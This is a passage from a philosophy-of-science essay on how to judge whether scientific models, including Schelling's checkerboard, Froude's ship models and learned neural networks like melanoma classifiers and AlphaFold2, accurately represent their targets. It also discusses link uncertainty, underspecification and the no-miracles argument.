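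Looser mappings avoid some of these failures. A homomorphism allows many objects in the target to correspond to one object in the model, as long as the relations carry over. For example, a model might divide a river into ten segments. If one point is at least as far upstream as another, the same must hold for their segments. Causal abstraction, a standard that some researchers apply to neural networks, extends this idea to interventions. Partial isomorphism, which Newton da Costa, Steven French and Otávio Bueno favour, allows a modeller to leave some relations undefined, so omissions don't count as errors. It is less clear how it helps with distortions, such as modelling the Sun as a perfect sphere.

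Structural accounts face the same objections about direction and error as similarity accounts, and their defenders answer the same way. Bas van Fraassen holds that a thing represents something only if somebody uses it to do so. A person proposes that a mapping holds, and the model is accurate if the mapping does hold.

Another difficulty, specific to structure, is that a mapping connects two structures, but a city or a river is a physical thing, so someone has to say which structure it has. In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman showed that claiming a target has a certain structure, without specifying the relations involved, tells us hardly anything beyond how many objects it contains. Suppose a model has four states that follow one another in a cycle, and we have any four teacups. In set theory a relation is just a list of pairs, so we can define one that holds between the first cup and the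 second, the second and the third, the third and the fourth, and the fourth and the first. Under that relation, the cups are isomorphic to the model.

One can answer Newman's objection by counting only relations that matter in the target, such as one state causing the next, but this means giving up the idea that structure alone is enough. The judge also needs evidence about which relations are real, which an intervention can provide.

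Van Fraassen takes the target's structure from the data, meaning measurements that scientists have processed. The measuring procedure then fixes the relations. Critics object that scientists want to represent the phenomenon and not just the data. Van Fraassen answers that the two don't differ in practice for the person using the model. That may be true for the user at the time, but it doesn't help a judge whose data are faulty, as with the uncorrected rain gauges. Another worry is that a theory would apply only to phenomena that someone has actually modelled. Frisch's *Users, Structures, and Representation* defends van Fraassen's kind of account against this worry.

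### Interpretation and keys

R. I. G. Hughes described modelling as three activities. A scientist takes the model to denote a target, demonstrates something about the model (by solving its equations, say), and interprets the result as a claim about the target. On this view, judging the model means checking that claim. Hughes didn't offer these activities as a definition of representation, and he wrote little about how interpretation works.

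Frigg and Nguyen's DEKI account fills this gap. The name stands for denotation, exemplification, keying up and imputation. In their book they explain it with a shipbuilder who has to choose an engine for an ocean liner and needs to know how strongly the water will resist the ship at a given speed. The shipbuilder tows a 1:100 scale model through a tank. Multiplying the measured resistance by 100 would give the wrong answer, as the engineer William Froude discovered in the nineteenth century. Froude's method treats total resistance as the sum of friction and the resistance that comes from making waves:

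$$R_C = R_F + R_W$$

Friction follows a formula that Froude obtained by towing planks with different surfaces through a tank. It is $R_F = fSV^{1.825}$, where $f$ depends on roughness and length, $S$ is the wetted area and $V$ is the speed. The shipbuilder subtracts the model's friction from its measured total to get its wave-making resistance. For the waves to have the same pattern, the two speeds must satisfy

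$$V_{\text{model}} = V_{\text{ship}}\sqrt{L_{\text{model}}/L_{\text{ship}}}$$

where $L$ is length, so a 1:100 model has to travel at a tenth of the ship's speed. The wave-making resistance then scales with the weight of water that each hull displaces, which at this scale means multiplying by about $100^3$, or a million.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the ship is to sail at 20 knots. The shipbuilder tows the model at 2 knots, measures 1.6 newtons of resistance, and calculates from the formula that friction accounts for 1.2 newtons of it. The remaining 0.4 newtons scale up to 400,000 newtons of wave-making resistance for the ship, and the shipbuilder adds the ship's own friction from the formula. Multiplying the model's total resistance by 100 would have given 160 newtons, far less than the ship's wave-making resistance alone.

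In DEKI's terms, the model denotes the ship. It also exemplifies its own resistance, which means that it has this property and the shipbuilder uses it to draw attention to the property, as a paint sample draws attention to its colour but not to its shape. Froude's rules are the key, which translates facts about the model into claims about the ship. The shipbuilder then imputes the translated resistance to the ship, and the model is accurate in this respect if the ship has that resistance. The model can be accurate even though its own resistance is very different from the ship's, so Nguyen and Frigg think that resemblance can't fully explain accuracy.

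### What the checkerboard shows about cities

Taken literally, Schelling's result is that weak preferences lead to segregation from almost any starting arrangement. That is too strong for real cities, where many other things affect where people live. Nguyen (2019), in *It's not a game*, argues that we shouldn't take such a model literally. The right key translates inevitability on the board into susceptibility in the city, and specific facts about the grid into less specific ones about neighbourhoods. The translated claim is that a city whose residents weakly prefer neighbours of their own race is susceptible to segregation. Nguyen thinks this is true, and that the model therefore represents cities accurately, though less precisely than a detailed model would. He compares the model to a colour-inverted photograph of Barack Obama. Someone who knows about the inversion can learn the same things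 from it as from an ordinary photograph, so it distorts Obama's colours without misrepresenting them.

There is decent evidence that the result doesn't depend on the details of Schelling's rules. Weisberg reports that it holds under changes in preferences, neighbourhood size and grid layout. *The Varieties of Schelling Model Experience* (2025) compared 54 versions of the rules and found only three classes of overall behaviour. But it also found that when residents demand a high share of similar neighbours, Schelling's all-or-nothing rule for contentment leaves so few acceptable squares that residents fail to coordinate. So the key should cover weak preferences but not very demanding ones.

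However, because the result is robust, a segregated city is poor evidence that its residents have the preferences Schelling described. In *Segregation That No One Seeks*, Muldoon, Smith and Weisberg (2010) made the model's residents prefer to be in the minority, and the residents still tended to end up segregated as long as they cared about the make-up of their wider community. A city would also be segregated if landlords and lenders kept two groups apart, whatever its residents wanted. Such a city might still be susceptible in Nguyen's sense, but the susceptibility would not explain its segregation. For this kind of reason, Alexander Reutlinger and colleagues accept the checkerboard only as an account of how segregation could come about. We have no well-confirmed theory of how the tendency to segregate combines with other causes in a city.

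Given these results, I think Nguyen is right about the weaker claim, but a key can also make a standard too easy to meet.

 

Anyone who can choose the key after seeing the results can weaken a claim from "will" to "tends to" to "might" until it is true. Jared Millson and Mark Risjord object that DEKI does not distinguish justified inferences from unjustified ones. Nguyen and Frigg do say that good keys come from background theory and observation. Froude based his key on experiments with planks and hulls, but nobody has done comparable work to support inferences from checkerboards to cities. A judge should therefore ask for the key in advance, along with the reasons for trusting it.

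### Inference

According to Mauricio Suárez, a model represents a target only if its users direct it at that target and it enables them to draw specific inferences about the target. These inferences may be false, so a model can misrepresent its target. The model is accurate to the extent that the inferences are true. Suárez chooses not to look for a deeper relation between model and target that would explain the inferences. In *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, Kieval calls such views deflationary and contrasts them with "substantive" views, which use similarity, shared structure or denotation to explain how a model can teach us about its target.

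Critics complained that Suárez left it mysterious where the inferences come from. Khalifa, Millson and Risjord (2022), in *Scientific Representation: An Inferentialist-Expressivist Manifesto*, try to supply what was missing. They study surrogative inferences, which have the form "the model says that P, so C", where C is a claim about the target. One of their examples is a pair of equations that Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra proposed for predators and prey:

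$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \alpha x - \beta xy, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = \delta xy - \gamma y$$

As pure mathematics, these equations describe two quantities that rise and fall in turn. To conclude anything about lynxes and rabbits, scientists have to secure what Khalifa and colleagues call five entitlements:

- Relevance: the model, as interpreted, can answer the question at hand. Without predators, the prey in these equations multiply for ever. That may be harmless if the question is why populations cycle, but not if it is how many rabbits an island can feed.
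- Characterisation: there are good biological reasons to read $x$ as the number of prey, $y$ as the number of predators and $\beta xy$ as the rate of predation.
- Measurement: any values put into the model come from a sound procedure. For Canadian lynxes and rabbits, ecologists used the Hudson's Bay Company's records of pelts, which show a ten-year cycle, and they have argued for decades about how to get good values from them.
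- Derivation: P really follows from the model. Setting both rates of change to zero, for example, gives a steady state at $x = \gamma/\delta$ and $y = \alpha/\beta$.
- No Defeaters: no known fact refutes the conclusion or undercuts the support for it. An epidemic among the rabbits might do either.

With these in place, scientists may infer that both populations would stay steady under certain conditions. They need no measurements for that conclusion, but they would need them to infer the number of lynxes. On this view, a model represents a target if and only if it has justified consequences of this kind that answer questions about the target.

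Justified conclusions can still be false, because a scientific community may have overlooked a defeater. So a judge has to check both whether the conclusions are true and whether people had good grounds for drawing them. Before the dredging, users of the Wilmington tide table had good grounds for their forecasts, and the forecasts were right. The dredging was a defeater, so anyone who kept using the old table lost those grounds, even on days when the forecast happened to be close.

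Some philosophers suspect that the five entitlements presuppose the relation they are meant to replace, because reading $x$ as the rabbit population looks a lot like saying that $x$ denotes the rabbits. Khalifa and colleagues reply that Characterisation connects a symbol to the words "rabbit population", and that every theory of scientific representation has to assume that words refer to things. They add that calling a model a representation endorses the inferences people draw from it, much as calling a sentence true endorses the sentence. The Stanford entry reports that Lorenzo Sartori still thinks the objection succeeds.

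For judging models, it matters more whether an inferential account can explain why the inferences succeed. If we know only that a model's conclusions keep turning out true, we have little reason to expect the next one to be true under new conditions. Khalifa and colleagues answer that adding "$\beta xy$ is similar to predation" would contribute nothing to the justification. They have a point, since the biological reasons for reading $\beta xy$ as predation already provide it. But those reasons concern how real lynxes and rabbits interact. The explanation of success therefore comes from facts about a particular target, and when nobody has those facts, calling the model a representation does not explain why its inferences succeed.

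### Parts, structure or conclusions

The simulation of the river at Wilmington shows how the choice of standard affects a verdict. A judge who follows Weisberg lists the model's parts and processes and looks for each in the river. The judge finds depth and the weakening of the tide by friction, but the friction setting is harder to match because it probably represents more than the roughness of the riverbed.

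A judge who looks for shared structure checks whether relations in the model also hold in the target system. The relation between depth and tidal range does, so by this standard a friction setting that is too large or too small doesn't count against the model.

Someone who follows DEKI asks for the key before judging the friction setting. The model is wrong if the key translates the setting as "roughness of the bed", but it may be right if the key translates it as "everything that slows the water". In the second case, the judge also has to check whether the modellers had a reason for that reading besides making the model count as correct.

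On an inferential standard, the judge assesses each conclusion separately. "Deepening the channel increased the tidal range" is true and well supported. The estimate for a worst-case hurricane, which nobody could check, is less well supported.

The judge should choose among these standards according to the claim being tested. If the claim is only that the model gives correct answers to certain questions, it is enough to check its conclusions and their grounds. If the claim is that the model responds correctly to changes, the judge needs to check its structure, with the relevant relations fixed in advance. If the claim is that the model contains the target's own mechanisms, the judge needs to compare the model's parts with the target's. This comparison is hardest for neural networks, because their parts rarely have an agreed meaning. Philosophers disagree about Sullivan's claim that a suitable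 key can make up for this.

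## Whether learned models can meet the philosophical standards

In 2017, Andre Esteva and colleagues presented a neural network that classifies photographs of skin lesions as cancerous or harmless. They reported that it recognised melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, at least as well as dermatologists. Doctors know a good deal about moles, but nobody can say how most of the network's millions of weights relate to them. Philosophers have therefore used the network to debate whether a learned model can represent its target correctly, or at all.

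### Meaningless weights and altered photographs

One doubt is whether the network's individual parts represent properties of the target. In a simple linear model of melanoma risk, the coefficient for age gives the change in risk for each extra year of life, other things being equal. A network's weights can't be interpreted this way. Kieval explains that the units often respond to odd mixtures of features, and that the layers are so entangled that nobody can isolate what one weight contributes. The philosopher Florian Boge concludes that a network's internal quantities are ambiguous at best and meaningless at worst. Duede adds that they are unstable, since adding one training example or repeating the training changes weights throughout the network. Two networks might classify nearly every mole alike and have no weight in common, so the value of one weight can hardly stand for one property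 of moles.

The other doubt concerns the data. The classifier accepts only images of 299 by 299 pixels, so Esteva's group had to resize their photographs. The network receives each image as a list of 268,203 numbers, three colour values for each pixel, which bears little resemblance to a photograph and even less to a mole. Michael Tamir and Elay Shech suggest that this kind of processing can undermine how well a model represents its target. They are not sceptical about learned models in general, and argue in *Understanding from Deep Learning Models in Context* (Shech and Tamir 2023) that studying a network's hidden layers (those between input and output) can improve our understanding of the target.

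### Learned models as toy models

Sullivan replies that people could make the same complaints about Schelling's checkerboard, yet social scientists learn from it. Philosophers explain this in two ways. Some, like Nguyen, say the checkerboard represents cities once we apply the right key. Others say its idealisations, the useful falsehoods built into it, can lead us to truths whether or not it represents anything. Sullivan thinks either explanation also works for learned models.

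She therefore rejects what she calls the ML representation hypothesis, that opaque learned models fail to give us understanding because they are unlike their targets and so do not represent them. Instead, she proposes the idealization failure hypothesis, that such models fail to give us understanding when their idealisations fail.

Sullivan finds idealisations at every stage of building a learned model, from the choice of architecture (the network's overall design) to the methods people use to explain its outputs. One of her examples is doubtful. She says that a fully connected network, in which every unit feeds every unit in the next layer, treats its input variables as independent. Such a network has no particular interaction between inputs built in, but this does not rule interactions out, and a large enough network can learn almost any of them. Her other examples are more convincing,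 especially the resized photographs and the networks that rely on a proxy instead of a cause.

She answers the worry about resizing with Nguyen's colour-inverted photograph, which someone can still interpret correctly if they know how it was changed. The comparison is not exact, because shrinking a photograph permanently discards detail and inverting its colours does not. But the lost detail only limits which questions the classifier can answer, without making its answers false.

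On Sullivan's account, two steps connect a network's weights to moles. First, an interpretability method turns the weights into features that people can recognise. A saliency map, for example, highlights the parts of a photograph that most affected the classification. Second, a key turns a fact about the network into a claim about skin. Suppose the maps for many melanomas highlight uneven pigment. The key then turns "The network classified this mole as a melanoma because of its uneven pigment" into "Uneven pigment indicates a susceptibility to melanoma", which is a weaker and more general claim, as with the checkerboard. The individual weights don't need to have meaning as long as the features do.

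Either step can go wrong. Julius Adebayo and colleagues scrambled the weights of trained networks and found that some popular saliency methods still produced much the same maps, so those maps could not have depended on what the networks had learned. The key can fail even when the map is right. If doctors tend to lay a ruler beside moles that worry them, the map might correctly show that the network relies on the rulers. The same key would then give "Rulers indicate a susceptibility to melanoma", which is an absurd claim about skin even though it is true of the photographs.

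Sullivan grants that the right key for a given model may be unknown, but she treats this as separate from whether the model represents its target. For someone judging the model, however, identifying the right key is the main problem, because almost any accurate classifier yields true claims under some key, even if only the claim that moles with high scores are more often cancerous.

Sullivan also leaves open what makes an idealisation fail. One answer, which she takes from Michael Strevens, is that a good idealisation distorts only things that make no difference to the outcome. By that test, resizing an image is harmless if it preserves the signs of melanoma. Relying on the ruler fails because removing the ruler would not change whether the mole is cancerous.

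### Interpretation, and architecture as a substitute

Kieval agrees with Sullivan that interpretation matters, but he doubts that users of generic networks interpret them. A generic network, in his sense, is a standard design that researchers apply to a scientific problem with little regard for theory about that problem. Schelling decided that the coins stood for residents and then reasoned about the coins, whereas users of a generic network put in a photograph and read off an answer. They do infer "the model says that P, so C", but they neither have nor need an agreed way of reading the model's parts.

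Kieval considers whether machine-learning researchers can secure the five entitlements that Khalifa and colleagues require. They can secure Relevance through their choices of design and data processing, Measurement through their choice of samples and input variables, and Derivation by running the network. But they lack Characterisation, the interpretation of the model's parts in terms of the target, so on this account a generic network does not represent its target, although its predictions do. Suárez's looser account might admit the network, if any practice of using one thing to draw conclusions about another is enough. Kieval is dissatisfied with both results because the stricter account excludes some of the most successful tools in science and the looser one makes representation close to trivial.

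Kieval proposes that a network's architecture can partly provide Characterisation. Researchers who know something about the target can build that knowledge into the network as a constraint on what it may learn. His example is AlphaFold2, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Its designers used the triangle inequality, which requires that the distance between two amino acids be no greater than the sum of their distances to a third. They arranged part of the network around triangles of amino acids so that its estimated distances would tend to be consistent with one another. Kieval calls this indirect characterisation. Researchers don't have to say what each unit means, but they gain some reason, which later evidence could overturn, to think that the network has learned real structure in the target.

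How much reason modelers gain to think that a network represents its target depends on which constraints they build into it. The triangle inequality holds for any three points in space, not just those in a protein. Building it into AlphaFold2 supports the claim that the network's distances fit together into a possible shape, but hardly supports the claim that the network represents how a chain of amino acids folds. *Put it to the Test* (Boge and Mosig, 2025) similarly argues that scientists have learned a lot about the shapes of proteins from AlphaFold2, but that it gives no mechanism to explain why proteins fold as they do.

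A generic network might also learn the right structure from data alone. Its lack of a built-in constraint removes one reason to expect this but is not evidence that it has failed. Experiments with networks trained on planetary orbits can test more directly whether architecture changes what a network learns.

It is also unclear how many models would qualify. *Machine learning and theory-ladenness* (2026) concludes that building learned models in science mostly does not depend on the theory of the field. Kieval, by contrast, thinks the most successful models tend to have designs tailored to their task. Both could be right if most models are generic but the most successful ones are tailored.

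### What interpretability methods explain

Sullivan's two-step map begins with an interpretability method, and Kieval thinks such methods are "directed at the wrong target". Researchers can use a probe to show that a network's activity carries information about some feature, and can alter the activity to show that the network's predictions depend on that information. In Kieval's view, these results explain the network and need not explain anything about the world.

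Boge and Mosig discuss two particle physics experiments that offer a way to test this view. Physicists had trained networks to tell collisions of interest from background events. One group added quantities derived from physical laws to the training data, and the networks hardly improved. Another group used a method they called data planing, which statistically removes information about such quantities from the data, and performance collapsed. The networks seem to have been extracting this information from the raw data without help.

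Data planing shows what information in the data a network needs, but not how the network stores or combines that information. Boge and Mosig therefore classify it as explainable AI only in a broad sense, which covers the patterns in the data as well as the workings of the model. In this case the finding does bear on the target, because the two kinds of collision differed mainly in those quantities. But the physicists could draw that conclusion only because they already had a theory of what the quantities were.

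Dermatologists have no theory of melanoma as exact as that, but they could still use saliency maps. Suppose the maps highlighted a colour pattern that no dermatologist had thought important. Researchers could test whether the pattern is a sign of melanoma by looking for it in new patients, taking biopsies of moles with and without it, and comparing the rates of cancer. Boge and Mosig ask for something like this when they say researchers should make the results of interpretability methods testable.

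Kieval is right that these methods cannot by themselves establish a claim about the target, and Boge and Mosig agree. But the phrase "the wrong target" is too strong, because researchers who did not know what the network responds to would not know which pattern to look for in the new patients.

### Link uncertainty

Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, uses the term "link uncertainty" for a lack of scientific and empirical evidence connecting a model to its target. She argues that link uncertainty, not the network's opacity, is the main obstacle to understanding the world through learned models. She supports this by comparing three networks that are about equally opaque.

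The melanoma classifier has the least link uncertainty of the three. Doctors already judge moles by their appearance and have extensive evidence linking appearance to cancer. The connection has limits, because the developers trained the network mostly on pale skin and it is unreliable on other skin.

Deep Patient, a network built at Mount Sinai in New York, predicts diseases from medical records. Its developers trained it on the records of about 700,000 patients and tested it on 76,214 of them for 78 conditions. It was more accurate than competing models and did surprisingly well on schizophrenia, which doctors find hard to predict. But it did poorly on uncomplicated diabetes, which should have been easy to predict. The developers suspected that this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had the test reveals little about a patient. If so, the network may partly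 be predicting other diseases from doctors' decisions to order tests. Sullivan concludes that the network suggests correlations worth investigating but does not yet explain why anyone falls ill.

The third network, by Wang and Kosinski, predicts sexual orientation from photographs on dating websites. Given five photographs each of a gay man and a straight man, it identified the gay man 91% of the time; the equivalent figure for women was 83%. Wang and Kosinski took this as support for a theory that prenatal hormones influence both orientation and the shape of the face. But the network also responded to grooming and to the way people pose for dating profiles, neither of which has anything to do with prenatal hormones. Sullivan adds that other research counts against the theory, and concludes that the network, despite its accuracy, gives no understanding of where sexual orientation comes from.

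Evidence that would reduce link uncertainty comes from outside the model, and the standards of the field determine how much is enough. For the checkerboard, it came from studies in the early 1990s that gave some support to the idea that preferences about neighbours influence where people live. For Deep Patient, Sullivan suggests further statistical models, clinical trials and studies that follow patients over time.

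Tamir and Shech divide link uncertainty into two kinds. There may be too little evidence of an empirical connection, or the data and the model may represent the wrong thing. Sullivan largely accepts this division in *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity* and gives an example of the second kind. A model that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as low-risk. They did die less often in the hospital records, but only because of the treatment hospitals already gave them. The model had found a real pattern in how patients fared under existing care, but anyone who used it to decide whom to treat would have sent home some of the patients who needed care most.

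### Whether we also need to understand the network

Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart accept that evidence for the link matters. They deny that it matters *instead of* understanding the network.

Sullivan compares the hidden details of a network to the code for a factorial (the product of all whole numbers up to a given one). A climate scientist does not need to know how a program calculates factorials, as long as it does so correctly. Räz and Beisbart reply that the scientist knows what a factorial is, whereas nobody has a comparable description of the function that a network computes. Even for handwritten digits on a grid of 28 by 28 black or white pixels, there are $2^{784}$ (about $10^{236}$) possible images, and researchers have labels for only 70,000.

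Räz and Beisbart also point out that researchers do not fully understand why networks do well on new cases. When one team randomly shuffled the labels on a set of training images, the networks memorised them anyway. The networks could have memorised the original data too, but they evidently learned something more general from it, and existing theory did not explain why. Räz and Beisbart argue that a network whose success we cannot explain may be succeeding for the wrong reasons, as the pneumonia model did, so we cannot use it to explain the target.

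Sullivan's examples support part of this reply. She can say that the link is weak for the face classifier only because people learned something about the network, that it responds to grooming and poses. In answering Tamir and Shech, she allows that reducing link uncertainty may require knowing which features most affect a model's output, and that how much one must know depends on the question.

Räz and Beisbart ask for more than this, namely a general theory of why networks succeed. They hope for mathematical limits on a network's error, which would make it unlikely that the network relies on misleading correlations. But such limits usually apply to new cases from the training distribution, where the misleading correlations still hold. The pneumonia model could have met a strict limit on its error in that hospital's records and still have been dangerous as a guide to treatment. The doctors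 needed to know that the model treated asthma as a sign of lower risk, and why asthma patients had survived. Boge and Mosig similarly argue that we need to know what a network has picked up on, but not how it works in general.

Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, disputes the comparison with toy models. Schelling started with a possible mechanism and had little data about real cities, whereas a learned model starts with data and so already has an empirical basis. According to Jensen, we instead lack knowledge of the causal mechanisms behind the dependencies the model has found, which she calls mechanism uncertainty. She would class learned models as phenomenological models, meaning models that, like a tide table, describe regularities without explaining them.

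The history of scurvy, which Boge and Mosig recount for another purpose, shows why the difference between a well-supported link and a known mechanism matters. In the eighteenth century, the naval surgeon James Lind showed by experiment that lemons cured the disease, but nobody knew how. The remedy sometimes failed when suppliers boiled the juice, stored it in copper or replaced the lemons with limes, and without the mechanism nobody could say why. The discovery of vitamin C explained the failures, which more trials with fresh lemons would not have done.

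Jensen's term is therefore a better guide to what evidence to look for when a correlation is secure. It fits less well when the correlation itself is in doubt. Wang and Kosinski's photographs came only from white Americans who were open about their orientation on dating sites, so it is doubtful that the correlation holds for people in general, whatever the mechanism. With a learned model, both the correlation and the mechanism behind it can be uncertain.

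### Facts and words

Duede holds a position between Sullivan's and Boge's. He thinks networks represent their targets, but only as highly idealised models do, and that we have no good general reason to assign meanings to their parts. His doubt about the network that grouped chemical elements applies to layers in general, because passing numbers through a series of functions is not the same as combining concepts. He compares the layers to a photograph of a painting of an orchard, which is a photograph of the painting even if it preserves information about the trees. Information can also get lost in a network, since changes to an image too small for people to see can completely alter its classification.

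Much of the disagreement between Duede, Sullivan and Kieval is about the word "represent". All three could accept that the melanoma classifier works well on pale skin, that its individual weights have no known meaning, and that a saliency map needs outside support before it justifies a claim about moles. Sullivan and Duede would still say the classifier represents moles, while Kieval probably would not, because Esteva's group used a standard image-recognition design. This difference alone would not lead them to expect different results from any experiment on the classifier.

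Räz and Beisbart's dispute with Sullivan is also partly about the meaning of a word, in this case "understanding". They agree that networks can suggest hypotheses and add to what we know about a subject, but they reserve "explanatory understanding" for cases where we come close to knowing the actual explanation.

Other disagreements are about facts. Kieval expects suitably constrained networks to be more likely to learn structure that carries over to new cases. Researchers can test this by training constrained and generic networks on the same data and comparing them under new conditions. Sullivan's two-step map depends on whether saliency maps and similar methods reliably identify the features a network uses, and experiments like Adebayo's can show that some do not. Duede's claim about parts concerns the evidence available in 2023, so researchers could overturn it for a particular network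 by finding a part that corresponds to something in the target and showing that the network relies on it.

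## What accurate prediction does and does not show

Researchers usually learn a neural network's predictive accuracy first, and often learn little else about it. How much they can infer about the target system from that accuracy depends on which other models would predict equally well. Two old models of planetary motion are a useful first example because we know exactly where they agree and differ.

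### The same planet around a heavier star

In 1618, Johannes Kepler found a rule that links the length of a planet's year, $T$, to its average distance from the Sun, $a$. With $T$ in Earth years and $a$ in Earth-Sun distances, the rule is

$$T^2 = a^3$$

Mars is 1.524 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, so Kepler's third law gives it a year of 1.88 Earth years, which is correct. Anyone could fit this rule to a table of planets' distances and orbital periods without knowing any physics. The rule would also pass a held-out test, because fitting it to the six planets Kepler knew correctly predicts the 84-year orbit of Uranus, which William Herschel discovered in 1781.

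Isaac Newton's law of gravitation leads to the planet's year by a different route. A star of mass $M$ pulls on a planet of mass $m$ with a force of $GMm/a^2$, where $G$ is a constant. Keeping the planet on a circular orbit takes a force of $4\pi^2ma/T^2$. Setting these equal gives

$$T^2 = \frac{4\pi^2}{GM}\,a^3, \qquad\text{or}\qquad T^2 = \frac{a^3}{M}$$

if we measure $M$ in multiples of the Sun's mass. For the Sun, $M = 1$ and the formula becomes Kepler's rule. Now take a planet at distance 1 from a star with twice the Sun's mass. Kepler's rule still gives a year of 1, but Newton's law gives $\sqrt{1/2} \approx 0.71$, or about 258 days.

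Observing more of the Sun's planets would hardly help anyone discover this error, because they all orbit the same star. A more powerful learning algorithm would not help either, since data in which the star's mass never varies contain no information about its effect. Someone could refit Kepler's rule to the heavier star's planets and get $T^2 = a^3/2$, much as NOAA could refit a tide table after dredging, but only after observing some of those planets.

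### Many models with nearly the same error

Any training distribution leaves room for disagreements like this one. Let $R_P(f)$ be the risk of a model $f$ on the training distribution $P$, and let $f^*$ be the best model available. The models within a small margin $\varepsilon$ of the best form the set

$$\mathcal{F}_\varepsilon = \{\, f : R_P(f) \le R_P(f^*) + \varepsilon \,\}$$

Predictions from models in this set can differ by any amount on cases that $P$ never includes. They can also differ greatly on cases that $P$ rarely includes, because rare cases hardly affect the average.

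Accuracy does carry over to some new conditions. Suppose a new distribution $Q$ contains only cases that $P$ also contains, and makes none of them more than $C$ times as common. If the loss is never negative, then

$$R_Q(f) \le C \cdot R_P(f)$$

A classifier that is wrong 1% of the time under $P$ is therefore wrong at most 10% of the time if no kind of case becomes more than ten times as common. But if the training table contains only planets of the Sun, no value of $C$ bounds how many times as common planets of the heavier star become.

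Statisticians have long known about this multiplicity. In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), Leo Breiman gave the example of choosing the best five of 30 variables for a regression. There are about 140,000 possible choices, and often many of the resulting models have errors within 1% of the lowest. Each implies that different variables matter. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

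In 2020, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues described the problem in modern machine learning and called it "underspecification". They trained networks repeatedly, changing only the random seed, which sets things like a network's starting weights. The networks had nearly the same held-out accuracy but performed differently on harder tests, such as medical images from a type of camera missing from the training data.

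A simple epidemic model can predict early case counts accurately even when its parameters are wrong. Early on, cases grow at the rate $\beta - \gamma$, where $\beta$ is the rate at which an infected person infects others and $1/\gamma$ is how long the person stays infectious. A growth rate of 0.2 a day fits $\beta = 0.7$ with an infectious period of two days and $\beta = 0.3$ with ten days equally well. If nobody intervenes, the share of the population that eventually catches the disease, $z$, satisfies $z = 1 - e^{-(\beta/\gamma)z}$, which gives 51% for the two-day period and 94% for the ten-day one. A small study of how long patients stay infectious would show which period is right, whereas more early case counts would fit both.

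Recent networks have the same problem. For example, Vafa and colleagues trained one that predicted orbits accurately but did not apply Newton's laws to new tasks.

### Open systems, and causes worth leaving out

*Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) argued that nobody can verify a model of a natural system, meaning show that it is true. Natural systems are never closed, so there may always be influences that the modeller has not measured. A different model could also have produced the same output.

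In a simple aquifer that drains into a river, for example, steady water levels in the wells depend on the *ratio* between how fast rain soaks in and how easily water passes through the rock. Doubling both leaves the levels unchanged but doubles the speed of the water. A model with both values at half their true size could therefore match every well and still predict that a pollutant will reach the river in 50 years when it will really take 25.

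Inferring that the model is true because its predictions match the levels in the wells would be the fallacy of affirming the consequent: if the model is true, the levels will match; they do match; therefore it is true. Oreskes and colleagues accept that a match confirms a model to some extent, but they think we can only evaluate models relative to one another, and that models are valuable mainly as aids to thinking. This view of their value seems too pessimistic. Forecasters check some models thousands of times, in conditions close to those in which they use them. Such a record can be excellent evidence that a model's next forecast under similar conditions will be good, though it can't prove that the model is true.

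Rykiel (1996) reports a related disagreement over whether modellers can validate a model or only invalidate it. Even invalidation is difficult, because a failed prediction in an open system may be due to an unknown influence.

A model can also predict *better* because it leaves out part of the truth. Galit Shmueli explained why in *To Explain or to Predict?* (2010). The expected squared error of a prediction has three parts:

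$$\text{expected error} = \text{noise} + \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

A less faithful model can predict better than a more faithful one. Leaving out a real cause adds bias, but including it adds variance, because the modeller has to estimate its effect from limited data. In the simplest case, $y = \beta x + \text{noise}$, leaving out $x$ gives better predictions on average whenever the true effect $\beta$ is smaller in size than the standard error of its estimate. Someone who only wants forecasts should then drop $x$, while someone who wants an explanation should keep it and collect more data.

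### The no-miracles argument

Predictive success still seems to be some evidence that a model represents its target correctly. Hilary Putnam argued in 1975 that the success of science would be a miracle unless its theories were at least approximately true. Philosophers call this the no-miracles argument.

The argument needs a base rate. Let $A$ mean that a model represents its target accurately and $S$ that it predicts successfully. By Bayes's theorem,

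$$P(A \mid S) = \frac{P(S \mid A)\,P(A)}{P(S \mid A)\,P(A) + P(S \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)}$$

Suppose that 90% of accurate models predict successfully and only 10% of inaccurate ones do. A successful model then has a 75% chance of being accurate if a quarter of all models are accurate, but only an 8% chance if one in a hundred is. Critics pointed out that the original argument omitted this base rate, the share of all models that are accurate. Some defenders now estimate it from a field's record of success. In this example, a base rate of one quarter would make 30% of all models successful, so they could infer that base rate from an observed success rate of 30%.

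*Explaining AI's successes* (2026) comes from philosophers who have extended the argument to AI in two versions. In the earlier version, they replace approximate truth with accurate representation, because a network does not consist of sentences that could be true or false. They compare it to a map, which can be accurate without being a sentence. They answer the objection that only people with intentions can represent things by arguing that, on leading theories of the mind, brain states get their content from causes, structure or function, and that a network's states could do the same. They also apply the argument to everything a system uses to get from input to output, since nobody can pick out a separate theory inside a network. Their main example is AlphaFold2, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins. They argue that it would probably not predict them so well if it systematically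 misrepresented the geometry of proteins.

The 2026 version is more cautious. It concludes that networks such as GraphCast, which forecasts weather, contain "quasi-representations", states that would count as representations if they were about something. This conclusion leaves open what makes a state be about anything, and an anti-realist can accept it. *Explaining AI's successes* claims only that the AI argument has whatever force the traditional one has, so someone who rejects the traditional argument can consistently reject both.

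For learned models, the most doubtful figure is the assumption that 10% of inaccurate models pass the test. Training selects networks for low error on one distribution, and many networks that are wrong about the target can achieve that. If 60% of inaccurate models passed, the chance that a successful model is accurate would fall from 75% to 33%, with the same base rate of one quarter. A field's record can't correct an error in this figure, because working back from the record already requires an assumption about how often inaccurate models succeed. The record may also be misleading because researchers seldom publish the networks that failed.

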